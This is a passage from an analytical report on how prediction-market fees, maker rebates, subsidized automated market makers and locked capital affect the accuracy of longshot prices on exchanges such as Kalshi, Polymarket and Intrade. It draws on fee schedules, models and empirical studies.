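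The derivation is mostly reassuring for someone who uses prices as forecasts, because a rebate has no effect on the midpoint if it moves both quotes by the same amount in opposite directions. How far this holds for longshots depends on the size of the rebates and on whether both quotes can move.

### The fee formulas

Kalshi charges takers 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) explains that Kalshi rounds the fee for the whole order up to the next cent. Before rounding, the fee per contract peaks at 1.75 cents when the price is 50 cents and falls toward zero as the price approaches $0 or $1.

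Kalshi also charges makers in some markets. According to InGame, the maker fee has the same form as the taker fee, with a multiplier of 0.0175, a quarter of the taker's. It replaced a flat fee of 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. The professional bettor Rufus Peabody had complained that the flat fee made golf tournaments, where long odds are common, unusually expensive to trade. In the derivation, a maker fee is a negative rebate, so it moves both quotes away from the middle.

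Polymarket uses the same formula without rounding up to whole cents, and charges only takers. Until November 20, 2026, when Polymarket revised its fees and rebates, the multiplier was 0.07 for crypto, 0.05 for sports, economics and several other categories, and 0.04 for politics, finance and technology. Trades on geopolitics were free, so they earned no rebates. Polymarket US, a separate exchange, charges takers 0.10% of the money paid for the contracts and pays makers the same amount, with a minimum of 0.1 cents per trade, according to its *Trading Fee Schedule* as of April 2026.

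At a price of 5 cents, these rules produce the following fees.

| | 1 contract | 100 contracts | Fee on 100, relative to the $5 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, taker | 1 cent | 34 cents | 6.8% |
| Kalshi, maker (some markets) | 1 cent | 9 cents | 1.8% |
| Polymarket, taker, crypto | 0.33 cents | 33 cents | 6.7% |
| Polymarket, taker, sports | 0.24 cents | 24 cents | 4.8% |
| Polymarket, taker, politics | 0.19 cents | 19 cents | 3.8% |
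| Polymarket US, taker | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.1% |

Rounding makes the smallest Kalshi orders very expensive. The formula gives a fee of a third of a cent for one contract at 5 cents, and Kalshi rounds it up to a full cent, which is 20% of the price. In practice the rounding is more complicated. 0xinsider reports that Kalshi tracks each trade's fee to a hundredth of a cent before rounding the customer's balance.

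The dollar fee is the same at 5 cents and at 95 cents, so it is a much larger percentage of the lower price. On Kalshi, someone who buys 100 Yes contracts at 5 cents pays a fee of 6.8% of the purchase price, while someone who takes the opposite position by buying 100 No contracts at 95 cents pays less than 0.4%.

### How the rebate fades toward 0 and 1

Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, in the version that applied until November 20, set aside a share of each market's taker fees: 15% for sports, 20% for crypto and 25% for all other markets with fees. It divided this pool among makers in proportion to C × rate × p × (1 − p), summed over their filled orders. The fee used the same formula, so a maker whose fills generated a tenth of a market's fees received a tenth of its pool, or 25% of the fees on those fills if the market had the 25% share. Other makers' activity did not affect this payment,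 whereas makers in the reward programs compete with one another.

Under the new rules, Polymarket pays each maker a percentage of the taker fees on that maker's own fills. The percentage depends on the maker's weighted volume over the previous 30 days and is 15% in the fourth tier. Makers with a weighted volume below $200,000 normally get nothing, so the rebate won't narrow the spread where they set the best quotes.

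With either method, the rebate shrinks along with the fee. For a political contract under the old rules:

| Price | Taker fee per share | Maker rebate per share | Rebate relative to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1.00 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.50% |
| 20 cents | 0.64 cents | 0.16 cents | 0.80% |
| 10 cents | 0.36 cents | 0.09 cents | 0.90% |
| 5 cents | 0.19 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.95% |
| 1 cent | 0.04 cents | 0.01 cents | 0.99% |

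The rebate is always less than 1% of the contract's price. Even if it raised only the bid, it would move the midpoint of a 5-cent contract by about 0.02 cents. The liquidity rewards in the earlier example were worth 2 cents per share bought, about 40 times the rebate at this price. The maker in that example would have to buy about 21,000 shares a day, rather than 500, for the rebates to equal those rewards.

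A minimum payment can break this pattern. Polymarket US pays makers at least 0.1 cents on any trade. That minimum is 10% of the price of a single 1-cent contract but only 0.1% of the price of 100 such contracts.

### Price steps and the last traded price

Makers can't move their quotes by 0.05 cents if the exchange accepts prices only in whole cents. Suppose a maker's break-even bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between one cent and the next. A rebate of 0.05 cents then lifts it past a permitted price about one time in twenty. When that happens, the bid rises by a full cent and the midpoint by half a cent, which is a tenth of a 5-cent price. Otherwise the bid stays the same. The average effect is therefore tiny, but a collector who looks at a single contract can't tell whether the rebate moved its price.

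Maker fees cause a second problem at the lowest prices, because no bid can be below one price step. If a contract worth 1.5 cents trades in whole cents and makers need to earn half a cent per share, they bid 1 cent and ask 2 cents, and the midpoint is right. If the exchange then charges makers 1 cent per share, a figure exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple, they raise the ask to 3 cents. They would also have to lower the bid to zero, which isn't possible, so they withdraw it. If another trader still has a bid at 1 cent, the midpoint rises by a third to 2 cents, although nobody has changed their mind about the event.

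A rebate equal to the maker fee reverses this. The ask returns to 2 cents while the bid stays at 1 cent, so the midpoint falls to 1.5 cents. Where the bid is stuck at the lowest step, then, maker fees raise the price of a longshot and rebates lower it. Just below $1, where the ask is stuck, fees lower the price and rebates raise it.

At every price level, a taker who buys trades at the ask, v + k − r, and a taker who sells trades at the bid, v − k + r. The midpoint averages the two, so the rebate r cancels out. The last traded price is only one of them, so it includes the maker's margin k, minus any rebate and plus any maker fee. If takers in a longshot market mostly buy Yes, the last price will tend to be too high, and a maker fee will add to the error. At 5 cents, Kalshi's maker fee adds less than 0.1 cents per contract on a large order, which is small next to an ordinary half-spread.

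The recorded price also omits the taker's fee. On Kalshi, a taker who buys 100 contracts at 5 cents pays 5.34 cents each, and one who sells 100 at 5 cents keeps 4.66 cents each. A last price of 5 cents could therefore come from a buyer who thinks the chance is above 5.34% or from a seller who thinks it is below 4.66%.

### Contracts that rarely trade

A rebate gives makers little reason to quote a longshot that hardly ever trades, because the rebate is tiny and they seldom collect it. Options exchanges have the same problem. The closest equivalent to a longshot contract in ordinary finance is an option to buy a stock index far above its current level, which costs very little and will almost certainly expire worthless. *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets* (Cohen, Drake et al., 2026) points out that exchanges pay makers to keep orders active in such options because trades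 are so rare. The paper calls these payments rebates, but this report classes them as liquidity rewards.

Cohen and colleagues model a single maker, who at each moment either matches the best available price or improves on it by one step. The exchange wants the maker to improve the price whenever there is room. They calculate how much more the exchange must pay for an improved quote than for a matching one, since the payments affect the maker's choice only through this difference. The required difference depends on the maker's inventory and dislike of risk.

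When the spread is at least four steps wide, almost no trades occur in their data, and any extra payment is enough to make the maker quote a better price. The maker takes little risk because hardly anyone will trade against the quote. This agrees with the earlier result that a small reward can support a large error in a quiet market. When the spread is narrower, the maker does trade, so inventory matters. A maker who already holds a large position needs a larger bonus to improve the bid and add to that position, whereas one who is short will bid without any payment.

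The model is theoretical and has only limited bearing on longshots. Deeply out-of-the-money options motivate it, but the numerical example uses two S&P 500 index options with strikes close to the index's level, one day before expiry. More importantly, the model assumes that the midpoint of the rest of the market equals the fair price, so it can show how payments narrow a spread but not whether they move the midpoint away from that price.

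### Which fees move prices and which only change returns

Fees also affect how many people want to buy each side of a contract. Whelan studies this by adding fees to the logarithmic model described earlier. Whelan assumes that beliefs are spread symmetrically around the true probability, so without fees the price would equal that probability.

Suppose the exchange charges a flat fee F to both sides, so that a Yes share costs p + F and a No share costs 1 − p + F. Anyone whose belief is within F of the price stays out of the market. When the price is about right, these are the people with the most accurate beliefs, which Whelan calls ironic. Their absence doesn't bias the price by itself, since the fee deters people on both sides equally. But it also changes how much the remaining traders buy. A trader with wealth w and belief b buys

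Yes shares: w(b − p − F) / [(p + F)(1 − p − F)]

No shares: w(p − b − F) / [(p − F)(1 − p + F)]

The numerators of the two formulas treat Yes and No alike. The denominators measure how risky each share is, and they are equal only when the price is 50 cents. At a price of 10 cents and a fee of 1 cent, a trader who thinks the price is too low buys 16% fewer Yes shares than the No shares they would buy if they thought it was too high by the same amount. The price of the longshot then has to fall below the true probability until traders want equal numbers of Yes and No shares.

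Whelan solves the model for four kinds of fee, all of which raise roughly similar revenue.

| Fee | Price of the least likely contracts | Loss to their buyers after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 cent, both sides | About 15% below the true probability | About 25% |
| 0.07P(1 − P), both sides | About 3% below | About 3.5% |
| 7% of winnings | Slightly below | A little more than under 0.07P(1 − P) |
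| 0.14P(1 − P), winners only | Slightly above | Similar to 0.07P(1 − P) |

For an event with a 5% chance, the same assumptions give a price of about 4.6 cents with the flat fee and 4.9 cents with Kalshi's formula. In the model, equal fees on both sides leave the price exactly equal to the probability only at 50 cents, though with Kalshi's formula the two are close at every price. The summary on the paper's cover states that they are equal, without this qualification.

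A flat fee can make buyers of longshots lose money even when the price is too low. A buyer who pays 4.6 cents plus a 1-cent fee for a share worth 5 cents loses about 11% on average. Someone who looked only at returns after fees might conclude that the price overstates the longshot's chances. If they then adjusted prices downward before training a forecaster, they would make the error worse. It is safer to compare the price itself with how often the events happen.

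Three of Whelan's four fees make longshots too cheap, which is the opposite of the usual favorite-longshot bias in prices. These fees are therefore a poor explanation for overpriced longshots, although they help explain why buyers of longshots lose money. Whelan's model matches all orders at once, so nobody is a maker or a taker, and it charges both sides equally. On Polymarket only the taker pays, so the model doesn't cover a longshot market where most takers are buying Yes and the fee falls mainly on them.

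### What happened when Polymarket introduced fees

Polymarket charged no trading fees for most of its history, then introduced them in stages, by category, in early 2026. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) use this staggered rollout to estimate the effects of fees. Their archive contains 1.2 billion trades from November 2022 to April 2026. They date the start of fees to January for crypto, February for some sports leagues and March for most other categories. For each month, they compare the change in markets that had begun charging fees with the change in markets that had not.

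In the main sample, the effective spread, estimated from the prices of successive trades, rose by 0.8 cents. The share of trading that looked like wash trading fell by 0.036 percentage points.

The spread widened even though Polymarket returned part of the fee to makers, which, by the simple derivation, should have narrowed the spread in trade prices. Qin and Yang suggest that the fee drove away casual traders, who are sensitive to cost, and left makers facing a larger proportion of informed ones. In the notation above, this would mean that k rose by more than r. They find that trading became more one-sided, which is often a sign of informed traders, but this measure was already changing before the fees began.

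They have several doubts of their own about reading the results as cause and effect:

- The spread and the wash-trading measure were stable before the fees started, but some of the other measures were not.
- Some of the results are implausibly precise. The spread estimate is 176 times its standard error, and Qin and Yang think the standard errors are too small.
- Their method can give biased answers when the effect differs between categories, and they leave a check with newer methods to later work.
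- Traders were moving to Polymarket's next set of contracts toward the end of the period.

The size of the effect is also open to doubt. The median effective spread rose by only about 0.1 cents, from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in the first four months of 2026, whereas an increase of 0.8 cents would have more than doubled it. Part of the difference could come from the months before fees began and from a changing mix of markets.

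The dates are another problem. Polymarket stated in January that it collected fees only in 15-minute crypto markets, where traders bet on whether a price will go up or down. Qin and Yang leave these markets out of their main sample. If they counted all other crypto markets as charging fees from January, they included markets that didn't yet charge fees. Pine Analytics, in *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, gives March 30 as the date fees began in the last group of categories, so the March figures for those categories would include only two days of trading with fees. It also describes a fee formula whose shape varied by category, unlike the current one.

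In principle, fees should reduce wash trading, because someone who trades with themselves pays the taker's fee and gets back only the maker's rebate. With a fee of 1 cent and a rebate of 25%, each share they trade costs them 0.75 cents, up from nothing. But the measured fall in wash trading is tiny, and the median proportion was already zero in every category. Qin and Yang detect wash trading by looking for trades that pass through a closed loop of up to five accounts, and they caution that nobody has checked this method against confirmed cases.

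The study also can't separate the effects of rebates from those of fees, because Polymarket introduced the two at about the same time. Bulusu (2026), in *Polymarket offers ‘maker rebate’ to increase liquidity in prediction markets*, reported the launch of rebates on January 7 for the same 15-minute markets that had just begun to charge fees. Qin and Yang date the rebates to February. They found that trading became more concentrated among the largest makers at about that time and attribute this to professionals attracted by the payments, which is plausible but based on a coincidence in timing. The fee in the 15-minute markets was also meant to deter traders from exploiting quotes that lagged behind the crypto exchanges. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, it reached about 3.15% of the price at 50 cents,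 enough to make this strategy unprofitable.

The study also doesn't show what happened to the midpoint, because the archive records trades but not order books. The estimates aren't broken down by price, so they don't show whether longshots responded differently. Even a reliable estimate of the spread would be weak evidence about accuracy. Across 1,019 resolved markets, Qin and Yang find that those with wider spreads had better Brier scores. They think this is because specialists dominate the small markets where spreads are wide, and they don't suggest that wide spreads improve forecasts.

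Testing the effect of rebates alone would require an exchange to change its rebate while keeping its fee the same. Polymarket seems to have done this once. From January 9 to 11 it paid makers 100% of the taker fees in its 15-minute crypto markets, and on January 12 it cut this to 20%. At 50 cents the rebate would have fallen from about 1.6 cents per share to 0.3 cents, and the simple derivation predicts that the spread widened by about 2.5 cents. The higher rebate lasted only three days, over a weekend, and 15-minute contracts differ greatly from a 5-cent contract on next year's election. But the predicted change is large enough that even this small experiment could refute it.

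## Automated market makers that are funded to lose money

Instead of paying people to offer trades through rewards and rebates, a sponsor can fund an automated market maker, which trades at prices set by a formula. The formula contains no information about the event, so the market maker tends to lose money to traders who have some, and the sponsor accepts the loss in exchange for a forecast. Companies subsidize their internal markets this way because a market with few traders may otherwise have no trades at all (Karimi and Dimitrov, *Risk Bias in Market Scoring Rules*).

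As with rewards for resting orders, a larger subsidy makes the price harder to move but doesn't raise the percentage return on correcting a longshot. With an automated market maker, a larger subsidy also keeps the price near its starting point.

### How the logarithmic rule sets a price

The standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. The market maker counts the Yes shares (q₁) and No shares (q₂) it has sold so far and calculates

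C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next tiny fraction of a Yes share is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. Before anyone has traded, both counts are zero and the price is 50 cents. If b is 100, the first ten Yes shares cost $5.12 in total and raise the price to 52.5 cents. If b is 1,000, the same purchase raises it to only 50.25 cents.

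The sponsor's loss is always less than b ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100. C starts at b ln 2, so the sponsor has collected C − b ln 2 from traders. If the event happens, the sponsor owes q₁ dollars and loses q₁ − C + b ln 2, which is less than b ln 2 because C is always larger than q₁. With n possible outcomes that open at equal prices, the limit is b ln n.

The cost of pushing the price down also follows from these formulas. The denominator of the price formula equals e^(C/b), so C = q₁ − b ln p. Someone who buys No shares leaves q₁ unchanged, and therefore pays

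b ln(p₀/p₁)

to move the Yes price from p₀ down to p₁. By the same reasoning, the trader's profit if the event doesn't happen is b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). If it does happen, the No shares are worthless and the trader loses the whole payment.

In both cases the trader's gain or loss is b times the change in the logarithmic score. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the market as a forecast that anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the new forecast's score and pays the old forecast's score. The payments in between cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the first and last forecasts' scores, however many people trade. The mechanism works even with a single trader, which is why *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) recommends it for thin markets.

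Sponsors can lower their expected cost by opening the market at their own estimate. If b is 100 and the sponsor thinks the event has a 5% chance, opening at 5% costs at most $20 on average, compared with up to $69 for opening at 50%. But if the event happens, a sponsor who opened at 5% can lose $300, because the b ln n limit applies only when the outcomes start at equal prices.

### Correcting a price from 5% to 1%

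Suppose b is 100, the price is 5 cents, and a trader knows the true chance is 1%. Moving the price to 1 cent costs 100 × ln 5, or $160.94, and buys 165.07 No shares. These shares are worth $163.42 on average, so the expected profit is $2.47. That is a 1.5% return on money the trader can't use until the contract resolves.

| b | Money tied up | Expected profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $161 | $2.47 | 1.5% |
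| 1,000 | $1,609 | $24.74 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | $16,094 | $247.36 | 1.5% |

The cost and the profit are both proportional to b, so the overall return doesn't depend on b. Neither does the return on each additional share, which starts at 4.2%, when a No share worth 99 cents costs 95, and falls to zero as the price approaches 99. A trader who needs a 2% return by the resolution date therefore stops buying when the Yes price reaches 2.9 cents, whether b is 100 or 10,000.

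In a 2018 post, the blogger TheZvi argued that a large enough subsidy "can make up for a lot" because it gives people enough profit to pursue. Like a deeper order book, a larger subsidy can make up for the fixed cost of research but not for a low return on capital. If learning that the chance is 1% takes $20 worth of research, nobody will do it for $2.47, but someone might for $24.74.

The rule also makes it much cheaper to push a longshot's price up than down. With b at 100, a trader can raise the price from 1 cent to 5 cents for $4.12, but pushing it back down costs $160.94. If the event doesn't happen, the second trader wins the first trader's $4.12. A few people who buy longshots for fun can therefore create errors that others have little incentive to correct. Raising b increases both amounts proportionally.

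Most of the subsidy goes to trades in the middle of the price range. If a market opens at 50% and the event doesn't happen, the sponsor pays at most $69.31. Of this, $64.19 goes to the traders who bring the price down to 5%, which leaves $5.13 for those who lower it further.

### When the price stays near its starting point

A large subsidy can also leave the price far from what traders believe, because they don't have enough money to move it. A trader with $100 who buys No in a market that opens at 50% moves the price to 18% if b is 100, but only to 45% if b is 1,000. Reaching 5% takes $230 in the first market and $2,303 in the second.

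A price of 45% is more misleading to someone collecting prices than an obviously untouched 50%, because it looks like a forecast. The trader who moved it there may have been certain that the event would not happen. Nobody can tell how confident the trader was from the price history without also knowing the liquidity parameter b and the amount traded.

If b is too small, each trade moves the price too much. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) shows that when traders continue to disagree, the price keeps fluctuating around its equilibrium, and moves further in one direction than the other. For example, if b is 100 and the price is 5 cents, buying 50 Yes shares raises it to 8.0 cents, and selling 50 lowers it to 3.1. If the two trades are equally common, the price after such a trade averages 5.5 cents, so averaging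 over time doesn't remove the error. If b is 1,000, the same trades move the price to 5.2 and 4.8 cents.

Hassoun (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets* that automated market makers respond to trades mechanically, regardless of the information behind them. An expert and a newcomer who buy the same number of shares move the price equally far.

### Evidence on the choice of b

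*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík et al., 2017) splits the error in a price into three parts. Sampling error arises because even the traders' combined information is imperfect, and it shrinks as more traders join. Market-maker bias is the difference between the price at which the traders would settle among themselves and the price at which they stop trading with the market maker. Convergence error is the difference between the current price and the price at which they stop trading. The sponsor controls the last two through b. A larger b increases the bias but makes the price converge in fewer trades.

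The bias exists because the traders in the model are risk-averse. As they buy, their positions become riskier, and they stop before the price reaches their belief. For a market with two outcomes that opens at 50%, in which all traders share one belief, the model's equilibrium condition simplifies to

log-odds of the final price = W/(W + b) × log-odds of the belief

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). W is the traders' combined tolerance for risk, in dollars, which Dudík and colleagues liken to the cash that they are willing to spend. The final prices for several beliefs and values of b are:

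| Traders' belief | b is a tenth of W | b is half of W | b equals W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

These are the prices after everyone has finished trading, so waiting longer doesn't correct them. Even a modest subsidy, with b at a tenth of W, inflates the price of a 1% event by half and that of a 30% event by only a twentieth. The formula pulls the price toward whatever price the market opened at. If b equals W and the sponsor opens the market at 5% instead of 50%, traders who believe the probability is 1% leave the price at 2.3% rather than 9.1%. For unlikely events, a sensible opening price may matter more than the size of the subsidy.

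Dudík and colleagues also simulated ten traders in a market with five outcomes, one with a true probability of 92% and four at 2%. Prices were closest to the traders' consensus with a large b after only a few trades, but smaller values did better as the number of trades grew. The researchers suggest setting b in proportion to the cash that traders are willing to spend.

A large b helps when there are few trades in the simulation because the simulated traders disagree wildly and can trade as much as they like. With a small b, each one would move the price most of the way to their own opinion. In the example where $100 barely moved the price, the trader is right but has too little money to correct the price when b is large. A sponsor who expects a few noisy traders should therefore choose a larger b than one who expects a few well-informed traders with little cash.

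Brahma and colleagues compared Hanson's logarithmic rule with a Bayesian market maker in a live experiment. Participants watched a point wander randomly across their screens and traded in two markets at once, one on its horizontal movement and one on its vertical, with a different market maker running each. The Bayesian maker updated its estimate from the trades and widened its spread when they didn't fit that estimate. At the same level of liquidity, its prices were more stable and its expected loss was smaller, but nothing capped its losses. Stable prices can still be out of date. In an earlier design of the same type, the estimate became too certain after a quiet period, and the market maker took very long to react to a sudden change.

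Karimi and Dimitrov (2024) studied whether markets should have a subsidized maker. *Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets* (Bergring, 2025) reports that they found subsidized scoring-rule markets contributed more to price discovery below roughly 982 trades, and order books contributed more above that. Their measure captures which market incorporates new information first and how much it contributes to the common long-run price, but a market could score well on it and still overprice every longshot.

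No published field experiment appears to have varied b at random across similar questions and compared Brier scores. Hassoun relates Brier scores on Polymarket to an estimate of how strongly prices respond to trades. But that estimate combines the market's liquidity with traders' risk tolerance, so it can't isolate the effect of b, which a sponsor could change.

### Constant-product pools and other formulas

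Many automated market makers on blockchains use a simpler rule. The sponsor deposits equal numbers of Yes and No shares in a pool, and every trade must keep the product of the two numbers constant:

x × y = k

If the pool holds x Yes shares and y No shares, the Yes price is y/(x + y). As people buy No, the pool fills with Yes shares and the Yes price falls. The sponsor can lose at most the deposit.

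*pm-AMM*, a paper from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, proposes a third formula, based on the losses a pool suffers when better-informed traders correct its price. With the constant-product and logarithmic rules, these losses are a large fraction of the pool's remaining value when the price is near 0 or 1. The pm-AMM offers less liquidity there and more around 0.5, so that the pool loses the same fraction of its value at every price. In a second version, the pool also shrinks as the resolution date approaches.

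The three formulas are easiest to compare when each pool opens at 50% and can lose at most $69.31, which is the logarithmic rule's maximum loss when b is 100.

| | Price after $100 of No purchases from 50% | Money needed to move 5% to 1% | Expected profit if the true chance is 1% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant product | 14% | $388 | $4.97 | 1.3% |
| Logarithmic rule | 18% | $161 | $2.47 | 1.5% |
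| pm-AMM, first version | 19% | $115 | $1.86 | 1.6% |

The constant-product pool is the easiest to move from 50% and the hardest to correct near zero. The pm-AMM takes the least money to correct near zero, but a small mistaken purchase there also moves its price the most. Under all three formulas, a larger deposit raises the cost of a correction and the profit from it in the same proportion, so the return stays the same.

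Paradigm derives its formula for outcomes like the final score of a basketball game, where information arrives at a steady rate. It warns that the model doesn't suit markets on one-off surprises, such as an earthquake before a certain date; many longshots are bets on such surprises.

Manifold, a play-money site, uses a weighted version of the constant-product rule, x^w × y^(1−w) = k. When the pool holds equal numbers of both shares, the price equals w, so a market's creator can open it at any probability. The creator pays for the initial pool, and other users can add to it. In a market that opens at 5% with a pool of 100, a trader needs 380 units of play money to move the price to 1%, for an expected profit of about 4 units. Play money earns no interest, but a trader can probably find a better return than 1.1% in another Manifold market. Users can also post limit orders, which add depth beyond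 what the formula provides.

Bergring writes that Othman and colleagues had two practical objections to the logarithmic rule, which were that someone has to choose b in advance and that b doesn't adjust to the amount of trading. Their liquidity-sensitive version replaces the fixed b with α(q₁ + q₂), so the price moves easily at first and becomes steadier as people buy more shares. If α is 0.036, b is about 100 when there are 2,800 shares outstanding and about 1,000 when there are 28,000.

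In return, the prices of Yes and No add up to more than $1. With this value of α, they total $1.05 when the market is evenly split. When the central estimate is 5%, a Yes share costs 5.7 cents and a No share costs 95.7 cents. Recording the Yes price alone overstates the probability by a seventh, and dividing it by the total barely helps, because the formula adds the same amount to both prices. Averaging the Yes price with $1 minus the No price corrects the error and gives 5 cents.

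This design suits a sponsor who can't predict how popular a market will be. But because b never falls while traders only buy, traders in a busy market have to buy a large number of shares to move the price when news arrives late.

### Polymarket's move to an order book

Polymarket used constant-product pools until late 2022. The liquidity providers who funded them hoped to profit from trading fees, typically 2%, but most ended up subsidizing the traders. Singh examined 2,643 pools and found that only 26% of liquidity providers made money. In every range of trading volume, the average loss from price changes exceeded the average fee income. The provider who earned the most in fees collected about $131,000 and lost $489,000.

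A liquidity provider's deposit loses value as the price moves toward 0 or 1, where every market ends. Someone who deposits $100 at a price of 50% and withdraws at 1% gets back shares worth $19.90, and it would take about $4,000 of trading at a 2% fee to recover the loss. Providers therefore withdrew before resolution, and some added money just before a trade and removed it within a minute or two to collect the fee. As a result, the pool's depth could change abruptly without any change in what people believed.

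The fee could also keep longshots overpriced. A trader who bought No shares from the pool paid a fee of 2% of the purchase amount, so even if the true chance of Yes was 1%, buying No stopped being profitable once the Yes price fell to 3 cents. Experienced traders could avoid most of this fee by paying $1 for a Yes share and a No share and selling the Yes share to the pool, because they then paid the fee on only a few cents.

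Singh reports that providing liquidity became much more profitable after the switch. Makers on an order book can change their quotes when news arrives, whereas a pool's price stays outdated until someone trades against it. Aldridge argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce, but that an order book makes the subsidized counterparty unnecessary once enough traders have arrived. Dubach finds in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that Polymarket attracted many makers. In the median of 600 markets, maker volume was as dispersed as it would be among 32 equally large makers, although a few markets depended on one to three.

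Polymarket still pays for liquidity through the order book rewards described earlier, but the payments now go to makers who choose their own prices. Whether this change made prices more accurate is unknown. Singh measures what providers earned, not how often events happened, and a comparison of calibration before and after 2022 would also reflect the large growth in trading and the change in the kinds of questions people bet on. A researcher who trains a forecaster on Polymarket's full history should at least treat the two periods separately, because in the earlier period the price of a thinly traded market may be little more than the price at which someone opened the pool.

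## Locked capital, interest on positions and price steps

Someone who bets against an overpriced longshot has to leave money with the exchange until the contract resolves. This is why the trader in the previous section, who needed a 2% return, stopped at 2.9 cents although the event had a 1% chance. The same limit applies in an order book. For contracts with months left to run, it allows much larger pricing errors near 0 and 1 than rebates do. Exchanges can reduce these errors by paying interest on positions or by returning money that a trader can't lose.

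### Where a rational trader stops

Let p be the price of a Yes share and q the true probability. A No share costs 1 − p and is worth 1 − q on average. Call the return that the trader could earn elsewhere over the contract's remaining life the hurdle rate, h. Buying No is worthwhile only while

(1 − q) / (1 − p) > 1 + h

so the price stops falling at

p = 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + h)

If q is 1% and h is 4%, the price stops at 4.8 cents, nearly five times the true probability. At the same h, it stops at 3.8 cents even for an impossible event.

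Buyers of Yes face the same hurdle, so they buy only below q/(1 + h), or 0.96 cents in this example. Between 0.96 and 4.8 cents, neither bet is worth making. This range is 3.8 cents wide for any probability, but its position around the true probability varies. For a 50% event it runs from 48.1 to 51.9 cents, so the price can be wrong by up to about 1.9 cents in either direction. Nearly all of the range lies above the true probability for a 1% event and below it for a 99% event, where the range runs from 95.2 to 99.04 cents.

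The formula explains why an overpriced longshot stays overpriced, but something else must first raise the price, such as people who overestimate the chance or enjoy the bet. The possible mispricing shrinks as resolution approaches. The table shows where the price of a 1% event stops falling, for a trader who could earn 4% or 10% a year elsewhere. For a 99% event, the price stops rising at 100 minus the figure shown.

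| Time to resolution | 4% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.5 cents | 18.2 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 6 months | 2.9 cents | 5.6 cents |
| 3 months | 2.0 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 1 month | 1.3 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 1 week | 1.1 cents | 1.2 cents |

A longshot's price can therefore drift down for two years without anyone changing their forecast. The formula also fits Polymarket's Jesus contract, which traded at 3 to 4 cents when its sponsor added rewards. The contract had 317 days left at that point, and traders who required a return of 4% a year would not push the price of an impossible event below 3.3 cents.

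Long waits also matter for contracts priced further from 0 and 1. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the example of a bettor who is 80% confident that JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election. It sets this bettor's maximum price at 64 cents, because US Treasury bonds would return about 16% over the four years. The correct maximum is 0.80/1.16, or about 69 cents, because the bettor gives up a 16% return on the price paid, not on a full dollar.

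### Disagreement, and the evidence from Intrade

Longshots can become overpriced even when nobody enjoys gambling, as long as traders disagree. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds a hurdle rate, the minimum return traders require, to Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets. With a price of 5 cents and a hurdle of 4%, only people who put the chance above 5.2% buy Yes, and only people who put it below 1.2% buy No. Everyone in between stays out, and most of them think the price is too high. For most plausible distributions of beliefs, the hurdle therefore reduces demand for No more than demand for Yes, which raises the longshot's price.

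They tested this on Intrade, an exchange for trading on sports, politics and other events. Their data cover 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets, most of which were open for more than a month. To keep the largest events from dominating, they drew ten transactions from each group of related markets. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid off 87.4%. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

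Prices more than 100 days from expiration were clearly too close to 50 cents, while prices near expiration were reasonably well calibrated. Neither trade size nor a market's total volume had a significant effect on this bias. We would expect this pattern if low returns on capital kept traders from correcting prices, because more trading doesn't raise those returns.

The errors were also about the size that discounting would produce. Someone who bought No at 80 cents when Yes cost 20 would have earned 5.9% on average, or 11.4% in political markets. Page and Clemen devised trading rules on the older half of their data and tested them on the newer half. The best rule, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below, returned 9.55%, but a discount rate of 25% would have eliminated the gain. They consider that rate somewhat high, so discounting may account for only part of the bias.

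Two other findings fit the model less well. Prices very close to 0 and 1 were better calibrated than the model allows. With savings accounts paying 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract with a year to run, yet people did. Page and Clemen suspect that some of them were gambling or trying to send a message through the price. Intrade also paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias was still present. Perhaps too few traders qualified, or the rate was too low for the best ones. A trader who makes 2% per trade can earn over 10% in five trades, and a year-long contract ties up the money needed to make them.

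A hurdle rate can't explain pricing errors close to resolution. Bürgi and colleagues find a favorite-longshot bias on Kalshi within ten days of closing, when a hurdle rate of 4% a year would add only about a tenth of a cent to the price of a 1% event.

### Measuring the cost of waiting on Polymarket

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates the hurdle rate from prices. It selects Polymarket contracts where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, then takes the highest prices at each time to resolution. If traders are virtually certain about those contracts, the gap between the price and $1 is the compensation they require for waiting. The average is between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how far below the very highest prices the estimate extends.

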